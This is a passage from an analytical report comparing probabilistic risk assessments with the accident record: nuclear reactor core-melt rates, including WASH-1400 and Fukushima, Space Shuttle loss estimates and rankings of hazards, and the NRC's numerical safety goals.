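| World, Raju's reactors | 8 | 20,200 | 4.0 | 1.7–7.8 | 0.001% |
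| Light-water, accidents | 2 | 16,000 | 1.3 | 0.2–4.5 | 19% |
| Light-water, reactors | 4 | 16,000 | 2.5 | 0.7–6.4 | 0.9% |
| United States | 1 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0.05–11 | 22% |

Two of the reactor-year totals are approximate. Rose and Sweeting count 3,731 American reactor-years to the end of 2011, and a little under a hundred reactors have run there since. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, made up 89% of the world's operating capacity, according to Power Technology. Their share of past reactor-years is smaller because many old gas-cooled reactors have closed, so the table uses an assumed share of 80%. The light-water rows leave out Greifswald, which would add one melt to each row.

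The observed rates differ only by a factor of about three, but they lead to very different conclusions about the American PRA average. Neither the American record alone nor light-water accidents alone give enough evidence to reject it. Compared with Raju's list of accidents, it looks far too low as a world average. The two rows that count reactors exaggerate the evidence against it, because the formula treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent.

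### Predicted totals beside the record

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) put the core-melt frequency at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Three Mile Island melted down when large American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a melt by then was about 2%. This suggests that the estimate was too low, although one early accident could have been bad luck.

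Before 1975, experts expected a severe accident no more than about once in a million operating years, according to a committee report in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990). WASH-1400's total was 50 times higher. The accidents since then show that the earlier belief was much less accurate than WASH-1400's estimate, which was at least a change in the right direction.

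American plants completed another round of studies in the mid-1990s. From the studies that covered fires and earthquakes as well as internal failures, Siu and colleagues derive an average frequency of about 10⁻⁴ a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 5,000 American reactor-years is 39%, so this total passes the test easily. But one accident is weak evidence. Even an average of 10⁻⁵ would give a chance of just under 5% and barely fail.

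Predictions for newer designs are much lower. Raju cites 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year for Areva's EPR, 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in India. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission had put the country's chance of a nuclear accident at "1-in-infinity". If every reactor in history had matched the EPR figure, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 2 million.

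Raju reaches a similar result with Bayesian statistics. He starts by assuming that every accident rate is equally likely, counts Fukushima as one accident, and calculates a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ or less. He also tries models in which safety improves exponentially over time or varies between regions, and still finds the vendors' figures virtually impossible to reconcile with the record.

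The extreme confidence applies to the reactors that produced the record. None of the accidents happened at an EPR, an AP1000 or a Kudankulam reactor, and the vendors claim that these designs are safer than their predecessors. Extending the result to them requires assuming a limit on how much a new design can improve. Raju's calculation still shows that a vendor needs strong evidence for an improvement of several hundredfold, and the PRA is most of that evidence.

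### Estimates after Fukushima and the regulator's reply

Several researchers published accident rates after 2011. The estimates that Siu and colleagues collected range from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, a factor of twenty, mainly because the researchers counted different reactors:

| Estimate | Melts per 10,000 reactor-years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 8 | World power reactors, including some experimental ones |
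| Cochran, 2011 | 20 | Boiling-water reactors with containments of two early types |
| Cochran, 2012 | 4 | World power reactors, without the questionable cases |
| Gallucci, 2012 | 1 | American reactors at inland sites |
| Gallucci, 2012 | 3 | World reactors at coastal sites |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 2 | World power reactors, Fukushima counted once |
| Lelieveld and others, 2012 | 2 | World power reactors, only the worst accidents |

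The highest figure comes from three melts, all at Fukushima, in 1,900 reactor-years. An analyst who picks a class of reactor because it has just had an accident will usually get a high rate, so this estimate deserves less weight than the worldwide ones. Rose and Sweeting's own figure, based on data to the end of 2011, is one accident in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

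George Apostolakis, who had defended PRA in 2003, was an NRC commissioner by 2013. He started the project that became the guide by Siu and colleagues in response to complaints that PRA totals were far below the accident statistics and that PRAs had not predicted Fukushima.

Siu and colleagues object that the statistics treat reactors as exchangeable, meaning identical in design and operated under the same conditions. But risk depends heavily on each plant's details. Even among American boiling-water reactors, PRA totals range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. Owners have also changed their plants in response to accidents and to PRAs. The guide therefore considers global averages too coarse for regulatory decisions, though it accepts that analysts should re-examine their methods if PRA totals differ greatly from those averages.

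This is a good objection to using a world average for one plant. It is a weaker defence of PRA totals in general, since a modern plant may well be safer than the historical average without being as safe as its PRA indicates. It also casts doubt on WASH-1400. The latest American PRAs, covering 61 reactors, again average about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If decades of improvements have made plants much safer, and the modern figure is right, the plants of 1975 must have been more dangerous than WASH-1400 calculated.

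Siu and colleagues call the match between the old and new totals largely coincidental, because WASH-1400 gave no figures for earthquakes or fires and modern studies do. Because the contributors to the total have changed, WASH-1400's total in this case agrees better with modern studies than its ranking of contributors does.

Researchers cannot easily use accidents to measure how much safer plants have become, so they turn to smaller events. Rose and Sweeting used two lists of these. The list published by the newspaper *The Guardian* had only 16 relevant events and showed no clear improvement after the earliest years. On a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the yearly chance of an incident or accident fell from 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Reporting may distort these figures. The United States had 54 known events but would have had about 15 at the rate seen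 in other countries. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American plants had more events or disclosed more of them.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures events by their cost in dollars and counts more than three times as many accidents as studies based on the IAEA's severity scale. Events costing over $20 million became substantially less frequent after Chernobyl, and their frequency then stayed roughly constant, according to a summary by Scientists for Global Responsibility. The researchers still expected an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years, according to the trade magazine ISHN. These studies support some improvement, but far less than the several hundredfold that the new designs would need.

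### What a small number of accidents can rule out

A very low predicted accident rate is hard to confirm even with a long period without accidents, though a few accidents can refute it. To be 95% confident that a rate is below λ per reactor-year, an operator needs about 3/λ reactor-years without an accident, which is 3 million reactor-years for a rate of 10⁻⁶. The 415 operating reactors listed by the IAEA (2026) would take about 7,200 years to accumulate that many. For a new design, 50 accident-free reactor-years show only that the rate is probably below 6 in 100 reactor-years.

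The lack of core melts since Fukushima is equally uninformative. Reactors ran for about 5,400 reactor-years between the end of 2011 and the end of 2024 without one. The chance of such a gap was 23% at Rose and Sweeting's rate and 76% at the American PRA average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The gap favours the PRA figure over the statistical one by only about three to one.

The earlier accidents favour the statistical figure, and much more strongly if Raju's list is right. Average rates between about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ are hard to exclude using the world data as a whole. This tenfold range includes rates both above and below the NRC's guideline of 10⁻⁴.

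### Near misses

Incidents that do not damage the core are much more common than accidents. The Lewis review of 1978 recommended analysing these incidents, known as precursors, with the methods of WASH-1400, and the NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks events by how close they came to core damage. Analysts set the failures that occurred as certain in a PRA and calculate the chance that the remaining protection would also have failed. *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* (Lochbaum, 2016) gives a simplified example with deliberately inflated numbers. After a loss of feedwater, five other systems could supply water to the core, and their chances of failing are 95%, 26%, 12%, 32% and 28%. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of core damage.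 If the third system was already out of service, its 12% becomes 100% and the result rises to 2.2%.

The average accident rate is the sum of all the events' probabilities of core damage, divided by the reactor-years in which the events happened. Three Mile Island counts as 1 in the sum because its core was damaged.

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied this approach to the reports that American plants had filed from 1969 to 1979 and identified 52 significant events. According to an NRC summary, they estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. That is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The NRC's 1984 reference document described the first precursor results as consistent with PRAs to within a factor of ten, but this range could be that close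 only to the PRAs with the highest total frequencies.

The NRC later acknowledged that the report was controversial because its estimate was so high. American reactors have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years. Even at the lower estimate, they should have had seven or eight core-damaging accidents, but they had none. If that estimate were right, the chance of having no such accidents would be less than 1 in 2,000. Either the plants became much safer after 1979, or the estimate was too high, or both. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the follow-up for 1980 and 1981, already found a lower average.

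The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 event reports from American plants for 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24 as potential precursors. These numbers are close to historical lows, which fits the claim that plants have improved since the 1970s.

Precursor estimates use far more data than a count of core melts, but they are only partly independent of PRA. Analysts take the first failures in each sequence from operating experience, then use a model to estimate the probability of the remaining failures. If the model underestimates the probability of common-cause failure, for example, it will also underestimate how close a near miss came to a core melt.

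The precursors may be more informative about rankings, because they show which kinds of trouble actually occur. The largest contributors in the first report included Three Mile Island, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and the Browns Ferry fire. Later entries include corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio, the regional blackout of August 2003 and an earthquake near North Anna in Virginia. Many of these fit the usual PRA categories, but corrosion that goes unnoticed for years is the sort of ageing problem that PRAs typically leave out.

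### Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 combined transients, small breaks and human error, the three contributors to risk that WASH-1400 had stressed. The plant lost its normal feedwater, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape as a small break would, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident noted that WASH-1400 had found this type of accident to be the most probable in a similar reactor. The 1990 committee report that Taylor forwarded repeats the point and treats the accident as, in effect, a confirmed prediction. Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400, sat on that committee, but the claim can be checked against the study, which was published more than three years before the accident.

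How strongly one such success supports the study's ranking depends on what the alternative would have predicted. Suppose WASH-1400 attributed 80% of the total risk to accidents of this kind, and someone who still thought large pipe breaks were the main danger attributed 10%. The accident would then favour the study's ranking by eight to one, which is good evidence for its ranking of these broad categories but not of the individual valves and pumps within them.

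The study was also less specific than the word "prediction" suggests. An event tree can include operators failing to start the emergency cooling, but at Three Mile Island the cooling started and the operators then reduced it. PRAs have long handled such harmful actions badly, as Apostolakis conceded. The ranking would have helped an engineer choose a research topic, but it would not have been enough to decide what to write in the operators' manual.

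The Browns Ferry fire clearly showed that the same ranking was wrong about fire, which it had rated as negligible. Siu and colleagues call the study's analysis of the fire cursory. Analysts then developed detailed fire models and used them in PRAs of the Zion and Indian Point plants. These and later studies found that fire could be important.

The ranking failed at Browns Ferry because the analysts had barely modelled fire. It succeeded at Three Mile Island on events they had examined in detail. This fits the NRC's position in 1984, when it had greater confidence in findings about internal accidents.

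WASH-1400 studied only two reactors in detail, and later PRAs showed that the leading contributors to risk vary from plant to plant. The NRC's objection to pooled accident statistics therefore also applies to a ranking of contributors taken from another plant.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

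The original design of the Fukushima Daiichi plant allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2008 its engineers also made a trial calculation, based on a government panel's view of where large earthquakes could happen, which gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for further study, and TEPCO had built no new defences when the tsunami arrived in March 2011. It reached about 14 to 15 metres, and the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level.

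The second kind was PRA. The company's PRAs of the plant covered accidents that start with failures inside it and left out tsunamis. The results therefore gave readers no reason to compare the cost of a sea wall with that of a better pump. Japan's first standard for a tsunami PRA appeared only after the accident.

American PRAs had already identified the kinds of failure that followed the flood, a complete blackout and the loss of cooling from the sea or a river, as important ways for a core to melt. In a breakdown that Lochbaum considers fairly representative of American pressurised-water reactors, loss of outside power accounts for 39% of core damage frequency, the largest share. PRAs had therefore ranked this kind of accident sequence near the top, but the PRAs of this plant omitted the initiating event that made it likely there.

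The omission also made redundancy look far more valuable than it was. Raju notes that the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 10⁻¹¹ a year. If a tsunami high enough to flood them arrives once in a thousand years, the chance is 10⁻³ a year, about a hundred million times higher.

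Most PRAs also study one reactor at a time, but at Fukushima problems at each reactor hampered work on its neighbours. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, a study of a whole American site, lists accidents involving several reactors at once, spent fuel storage, and accidents during shutdown among the risks that earlier studies of this kind had not considered. A ranking computed for a single reactor cannot show its operators that they should prepare for an explosion at a neighbouring one.

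## Space Shuttle predictions compared with flights

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its boosters. Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, on the 113th flight. The loss rate was about 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. Analysts estimated the Shuttle's risk many times, before and after both accidents, so their totals and rankings can be compared with the flight record.

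### Why NASA gave up numerical estimates

NASA used numerical risk analysis early in the Apollo programme and then stopped. The usual account is that managers abandoned the method because its results were so discouraging. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, support this account and blame overcautious analysts, who entered pessimistic figures for each subsystem and so calculated a very small chance of a successful mission. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, also attributes the decision to unacceptably pessimistic results.

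Sources disagree about whether the results were wrong. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say they greatly overestimated the risk. But Jones (2019) writes in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that people at NASA believed the prediction of many astronaut deaths and ended the analysis because it could harm the programme.

Six of the seven attempted Moon landings succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of a very small chance of success. No astronaut died on Apollo's eleven crewed flights, but that record rules out only a risk of death above 24% per flight, at 95% confidence, so the forecasts of fatal accidents could have been about right. These accounts all date from decades later, so NASA's motive is less certain than the outcome. Bell and Esch (1989), in *The Space Shuttle*, confirm that the agency relied on design techniques rather than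 PRA until the Challenger accident.

### Estimates before Challenger

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

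The managers' figure did not come from a PRA. NASA officials argued that the Shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. They also argued that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that slightly better than 1 in 100 was possible with great care. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so even if each failed only once in 100 flights, their failures alone would destroy about one flight in 50.

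Contractors had also carried out a few small risk studies. NASA told the analysts to use its experts' opinions as data, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, and those experts put the probability of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The resulting estimates of total risk were around one in several thousand. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists one such study, by the Wiggins company, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and another analysis, by Weatherwax, at 1 in 35.

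The chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was 2.5% at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight, and 52% at 1 in 35. The Wiggins study is the more relevant failure for judging PRA because it at least had the form of a risk analysis, but its calculations could not correct for a guessed booster figure.

Engineers disagreed widely about the risk of main engine failure, so the estimates do not simply show that engineers knew the risk and managers did not. Feynman heard 1 in 100,000 from management and 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall center. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, at least a hundred times the Rocketdyne estimate.

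### The review of NASA's methods after Challenger

The commission asked for an outside audit of how NASA assessed risk. The National Research Council responded with *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), by a committee under Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general.

NASA's main tool was the critical items list. Engineers examined how each part of the Shuttle could fail and listed those whose failure could destroy the vehicle or end the mission. For every listed part, somebody wrote a justification for flying with it. In the chapter *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, the committee objected that nobody formally estimated how likely these failures were, although engineers often had relevant test data. Managers therefore had little basis for comparing the risks.

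The list had also become very long. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the number of critical items rose from 2,369 to 4,686 when NASA and its contractors reviewed the list after Challenger. The list could not show when a set of backups that often fail together mattered more than a part that could destroy the Shuttle but almost never fails.

The committee's appendix, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, begins with the total risk of losing the vehicle, even though the committee called for "objective, quantifiable measures of relative risk", which sounds like the practitioners' preference for rankings. In the appendix's method, the reader imagines many thousands of launches and draws a probability curve for the fraction that would end with the loss of the vehicle. Managers would then break this figure down, level by level, to see where most of the risk came from.

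### Shuttle PRA totals and the flight record

Outside pressure led to NASA's first PRA total of this period. The Galileo probe carried plutonium, so NASA had to fund an independent study of the Shuttle that would launch it. The 1989 study covered only the ascent and gave a median of 1 in 78. In 1995 NASA paid for the first attempt at a PRA of a whole mission, which put the chance of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76, a range Apostolakis describes as a 90% interval. Benjamin and colleagues give its central figure as 1 in 131, while The New York Times reported 1 in 145. Benjamin and colleagues also list a narrower PRA from 1998. The last two PRAs in the table appear in Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*.

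The last column gives the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights if the central estimate had been true throughout.

| Estimate | Central figure | 90% interval | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, before 1986 (no PRA) | 1 in 100,000 | None | About 1 in a million |
| PRA for Galileo, 1989 (ascent only) | 1 in 78 | Not given here | 52% |
| First full-mission PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 | 28% |
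| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 | Not given here | 11% |
| NASA PRA, 2006 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 45 | 60% |
| NASA PRA, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 | 47% |

Every PRA total in the table is consistent with the flight record, but the management figure is not. The PRA totals differ by a factor of 3.5, which is small compared with the thousandfold range Feynman found.

However, this test is easy to pass, because the 2006 and 2009 analyses were done after both accidents. The 1995 analysis was done after Challenger, so only later flights can test its forecast. The Shuttle flew 62 more times after that analysis, with one loss. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 24% at the low end of the 1995 interval and 56% at the high end. It would still have been 6% at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight, so these flights are only weak evidence against a much lower risk.

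Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their 2009 mean "highly agrees with flight history", which was then two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. They were comparing the risk of the improved 2009 vehicle with the average for all the vehicles flown since 1981. If the improvements had worked, the two figures should have differed, and NASA's later analysis suggests that they should have differed a great deal.

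### The first flights in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the final Shuttle PRA to estimate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. According to Boyer, Hamlin started with the vehicle as it was at the end of the programme and undid the design and operating changes one at a time. Each reversal restored a hazard that NASA had since reduced.

By this calculation, the risk was 1 in 12 on the first flight, about 1 in 10 by the time of the Challenger accident, and 1 in 90 by the end of the program. (A press account reposted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights.) Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of risk. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external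 fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the vehicle, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

The flight record is consistent with these high figures but does not confirm them. If the risk of loss were 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of no more than one loss in the first 25 flights would be 27%.

Benjamin and colleagues then estimated the risk that a careful PRA would have given at the time. In the hindsight model, they replaced the figures for the two hazards that the accidents had exposed, debris strikes during ascent and failure of the solid rocket motors, with the much lower values assessed at the end of the programme. This reduced the estimated risk of the first flight from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. Just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what such a PRA would have predicted, and before the 87th flight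 about three times.

The ranking of hazards would have been further off than the total risk. From Benjamin and colleagues' figures, debris and solid rocket motors made up about 73% of the first flight's risk in hindsight, but would have appeared to make up about 7%. The total would have been too low by a factor of 3.5, and the share of these two hazards, the most important ones, by a factor of ten. A manager who read an estimate of 1 in 42 in 1981 would have had good reason to worry, but would probably have spent the money on parts that contributed less to the risk.

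That comparison depends on what one thinks analysts could have known. The substituted value for the rocket motors is about 1 in 1,500, far below the failure rate of earlier solid rockets. An analyst who had used Ullian's data would have ranked the boosters near the top of the list of risks. Both hazards had also appeared before the accidents. Gas had eroded booster seals on several flights before Challenger, and managers took those flights' safe return as evidence that the seals were good enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, yet debris damaged Columbia so badly on the first Shuttle flight that workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Much of the gap between predicted and actual risk therefore arose because people discounted evidence they had seen.

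Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same gap in other rockets by comparing the total failure rate of early flights with the part they attributed to known causes. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers had developed in great haste, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was close to 1 for Delta, whose designers had already replaced the unreliable parts of its predecessor, Thor. Benjamin and colleagues propose that anyone checking a new system against a numerical safety limit should add an allowance for unknown or underestimated hazards, based on how new the design is.

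An allowance like this can make a total more accurate, but it cannot correct a ranking because it does not identify the missing hazard.

### The auxiliary power units

The Shuttle's auxiliary power units drove the hydraulic systems that steered the vehicle during launch and landing. They ran on hydrazine, which can catch fire if it leaks. After Challenger, NASA commissioned a trial PRA of these units to see whether the method could reveal dangers that the traditional analysis had missed.

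Apostolakis reports that engineers had already identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on the critical items list. The PRA attributed 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. So at least 88 of the 106 listed scenarios together contributed at most 1% of that probability.

The finding that a few scenarios dominate is fairly robust. If the analysts had underestimated all the other scenarios tenfold, those scenarios would still account for only about 9% of the risk. Errors of that size could, however, change the order within the top 20. No outside check showed that the PRA had picked the right 20, but the two missing scenarios needed only to be plausible and serious to justify a closer look.

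The trial also changed how engineers thought about backups. An extra power unit protects against the failure of the others, but it also adds another place where hydrazine can leak. Paté-Cornell and Dillon write that one lesson of the early PRAs was that adding a backup does not always make a system safer. Engineers cannot compare the benefit of a backup with its added risk by listing failures and examining them one at a time.

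### The heat-shield tiles

Thousands of tiles protected the Shuttle's aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and Paul Fischbeck reported to NASA on which tiles mattered most. They later published the work as *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*.

They divided the vehicle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

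- a tile comes off, because of a weak bond or a debris strike
- its neighbours follow
- heat burns through the exposed skin
- the burn-through destroys something vital underneath.

They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. On average, each of these tiles contributed about 32 times as much risk as each of the others. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so inspectors who chose tiles by temperature alone would have missed them.

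Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA check the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the external tank and boosters, because it could come loose and hit the tiles. They calculated that such measures could cut the risk from tile failure by about 70%. They estimated that tiles accounted for about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk, so this would have lowered the total by about 7%.

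NASA followed part of the advice. In Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), Paté-Cornell says that the Kennedy center in Florida ran special tests on the critical zones, while the Johnson center in Houston decided that the report was no reason to change tile maintenance. She was told that the Marshall center in Alabama reinforced the attachment of the foam. Fischbeck told reporters that NASA had changed materials and flight rules to reduce the danger from debris, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck wrote the study themselves, and neither gives a measured fall in debris strikes. The later change in how NASA applied the foam increased the strikes again.

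The study's ranking did not include the part of Columbia that failed. Foam from the tank hit the left wing during launch, and investigators later found that it had critically damaged the wing's leading edge, as Spaceflight Now reports. The leading edge was made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles. Before that finding, the study seemed to have predicted the accident, and Fischbeck called the tiles "a major culprit" in the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*.

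The study correctly identified the source of the danger and one remedy, since better-attached foam would have protected the carbon panels as well as the tiles. This advice came more from tracing what could knock tiles off than from ranking them. One NASA center managed the tank and another the tiles, and engineers connected the two only after a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile. An engineer using only the ranking would have inspected the right tiles but not the wing's leading edge.

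### How the leading contributors changed

Hamlin and colleagues published the top ten scenarios of the 2009 PRA beside their 2006 ranks, so readers can check whether the order was stable.

| Scenario | Rank in 2006 | Rank in 2009 | Probability in 2006 | Probability in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteoroids or orbital debris hit the Shuttle | 2 | 1 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 277 |
| Main engine fails catastrophically | 3 | 2 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 652 |
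| Debris hits the heat shield during ascent | 1 | 3 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 840 |
| Crew error during entry | 4 | 4 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,220 |
| Solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,530 | 1 in 1,530 |
| Shared failure of electrical power in orbit | 12 | 6 | 1 in 5,510 | 1 in 5,510 |
| Shaft seal breaks in a booster power unit | 8 | 7 | 1 in 3,150 | 1 in 5,890 |
| Debris from booster separation hits the windows | 14 | 8 | 1 in 6,480 | 1 in 6,480 |
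| Cracked turbine wheel in an orbiter power unit | Not ranked | 9 | None | 1 in 6,640 |
| Shared failure of the orbiter's power units on entry | 24 | 10 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 7,350 |

The same five scenarios led both lists and made up two-thirds of the 2009 total. Only one of the next five had been in the top ten before.

Some risks moved in the ranking because the Shuttle itself changed, as they should in an accurate ranking. The risk from debris during ascent fell by about 70%. Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of the reduction to less foam coming off the tank and half to new ways of inspecting and repairing the heat shield in orbit or rescuing the crew. Loss of a tile through a failed bond dropped from seventh place to thirtieth because astronauts could now repair the damage or wait for rescue.

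Other items moved in the ranking because analysts changed their minds. Leaks from the orbiter's power units fell from sixth to fifteenth after the analysts corrected the model and reconsidered a fire on the ninth mission. The cracked turbine wheel entered the list because they judged the earlier figures unsubstantiated, and they expected it to leave again once they accounted for the inspections already in place. The electrical failure rose six places with no change in its probability, because items above it had fallen.

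An estimate can also stay steady because large revisions offset each other. The estimate for meteoroids and orbital debris barely changed, but new tests of the wing's carbon panels would have roughly doubled it if NASA had not introduced inspection, repair and rescue at the same time.

The 2006 and 2009 lists come from successive versions of one model, and NASA produced both after Columbia. Earlier models differed more in scope. The 1995 PRA left out some components that its analysts assumed were unimportant, as well as meteoroid damage to anything except the tiles. Two years later, a National Research Council review called meteoroids and orbital debris the greatest single threat to the Shuttle on some missions. According to *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, the reviewers thought NASA had put much less effort into this danger than into comparable ones such as engine failure. Meteoroids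 and orbital debris ranked first in the 2009 PRA, with 31% of the total risk.

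## Rules and decisions that rest on absolute figures

A ranking cannot show whether a reactor or a spacecraft is safe enough, so agencies since the 1980s have put absolute figures into rules and contracts. Their own experts had warned that such figures were weak, and the agencies mostly dealt with this by restricting what the figures could be used to decide.

### Why regulators wanted numbers

In January 1979 the NRC barred its staff from using absolute estimates uncritically. Four months later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the agency to consider setting numerical safety goals. Hossein Nourbakhsh reports in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that the committee admitted that risk was hard to quantify and that many decisions would rest mainly on engineering judgement, but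 thought that people exercising judgement needed a yardstick.

A numerical goal gives a regulator a point at which to stop seeking safety improvements. American law requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and early regulators never directly addressed how safe was safe enough. A trial version of the goals in 1983 included an explicit rule that once a plant met every numerical objective, the staff were to do no further cost-benefit analysis of improvements.

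Goals could also help regulators treat owners more equally. Without a common figure, one owner might have to install expensive equipment to reduce a small risk while another did nothing about a larger one. The committee argued in 1987 that goals would make it easier for the NRC and the industry to make "balanced and consistent decisions".

In 1980 the committee also tentatively proposed that owners should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. It reasoned that unlimited spending on reducing technological risk could destabilise a country's economy and so create new risks.

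### The safety goals of 1986

The NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986. Two are in words: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
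- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Later guidance for new reactors converts these into 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year.

Analysts need a Level 3 PRA to check a plant against these objectives directly, and its results are the most uncertain. The NRC therefore wanted a simpler substitute. Its 1982 and 1983 drafts said that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the commissioners left this limit out of the final statement. In June 1990 they brought the figure back as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations that prevent accidents.

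In the same memorandum, the commissioners wrote that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They also told the staff to use the safety goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to the NRC (1998). These positions are compatible because the goals were for judging whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, while each licensing decision depended on whether the plant complied with those regulations.

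The figure of 10⁻⁴ is a target for the industry rather than a forecast. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, partly because the committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a plant was much safer than that, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. Because of this doubt, it also proposed a limit on the chance that a core melt would lead to a large release. A hundred reactors, each with exactly a 10⁻⁴ chance of core damage per year, would have one such accident a century on average. The accident record is too limited to show whether the industry meets the target.

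In 1986 the commissioners also proposed that a "large release" of radioactivity should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, a round number chosen for simplicity to stand for the health objectives. They did not define "large", and the staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the limit several powers of ten stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them stop looking.

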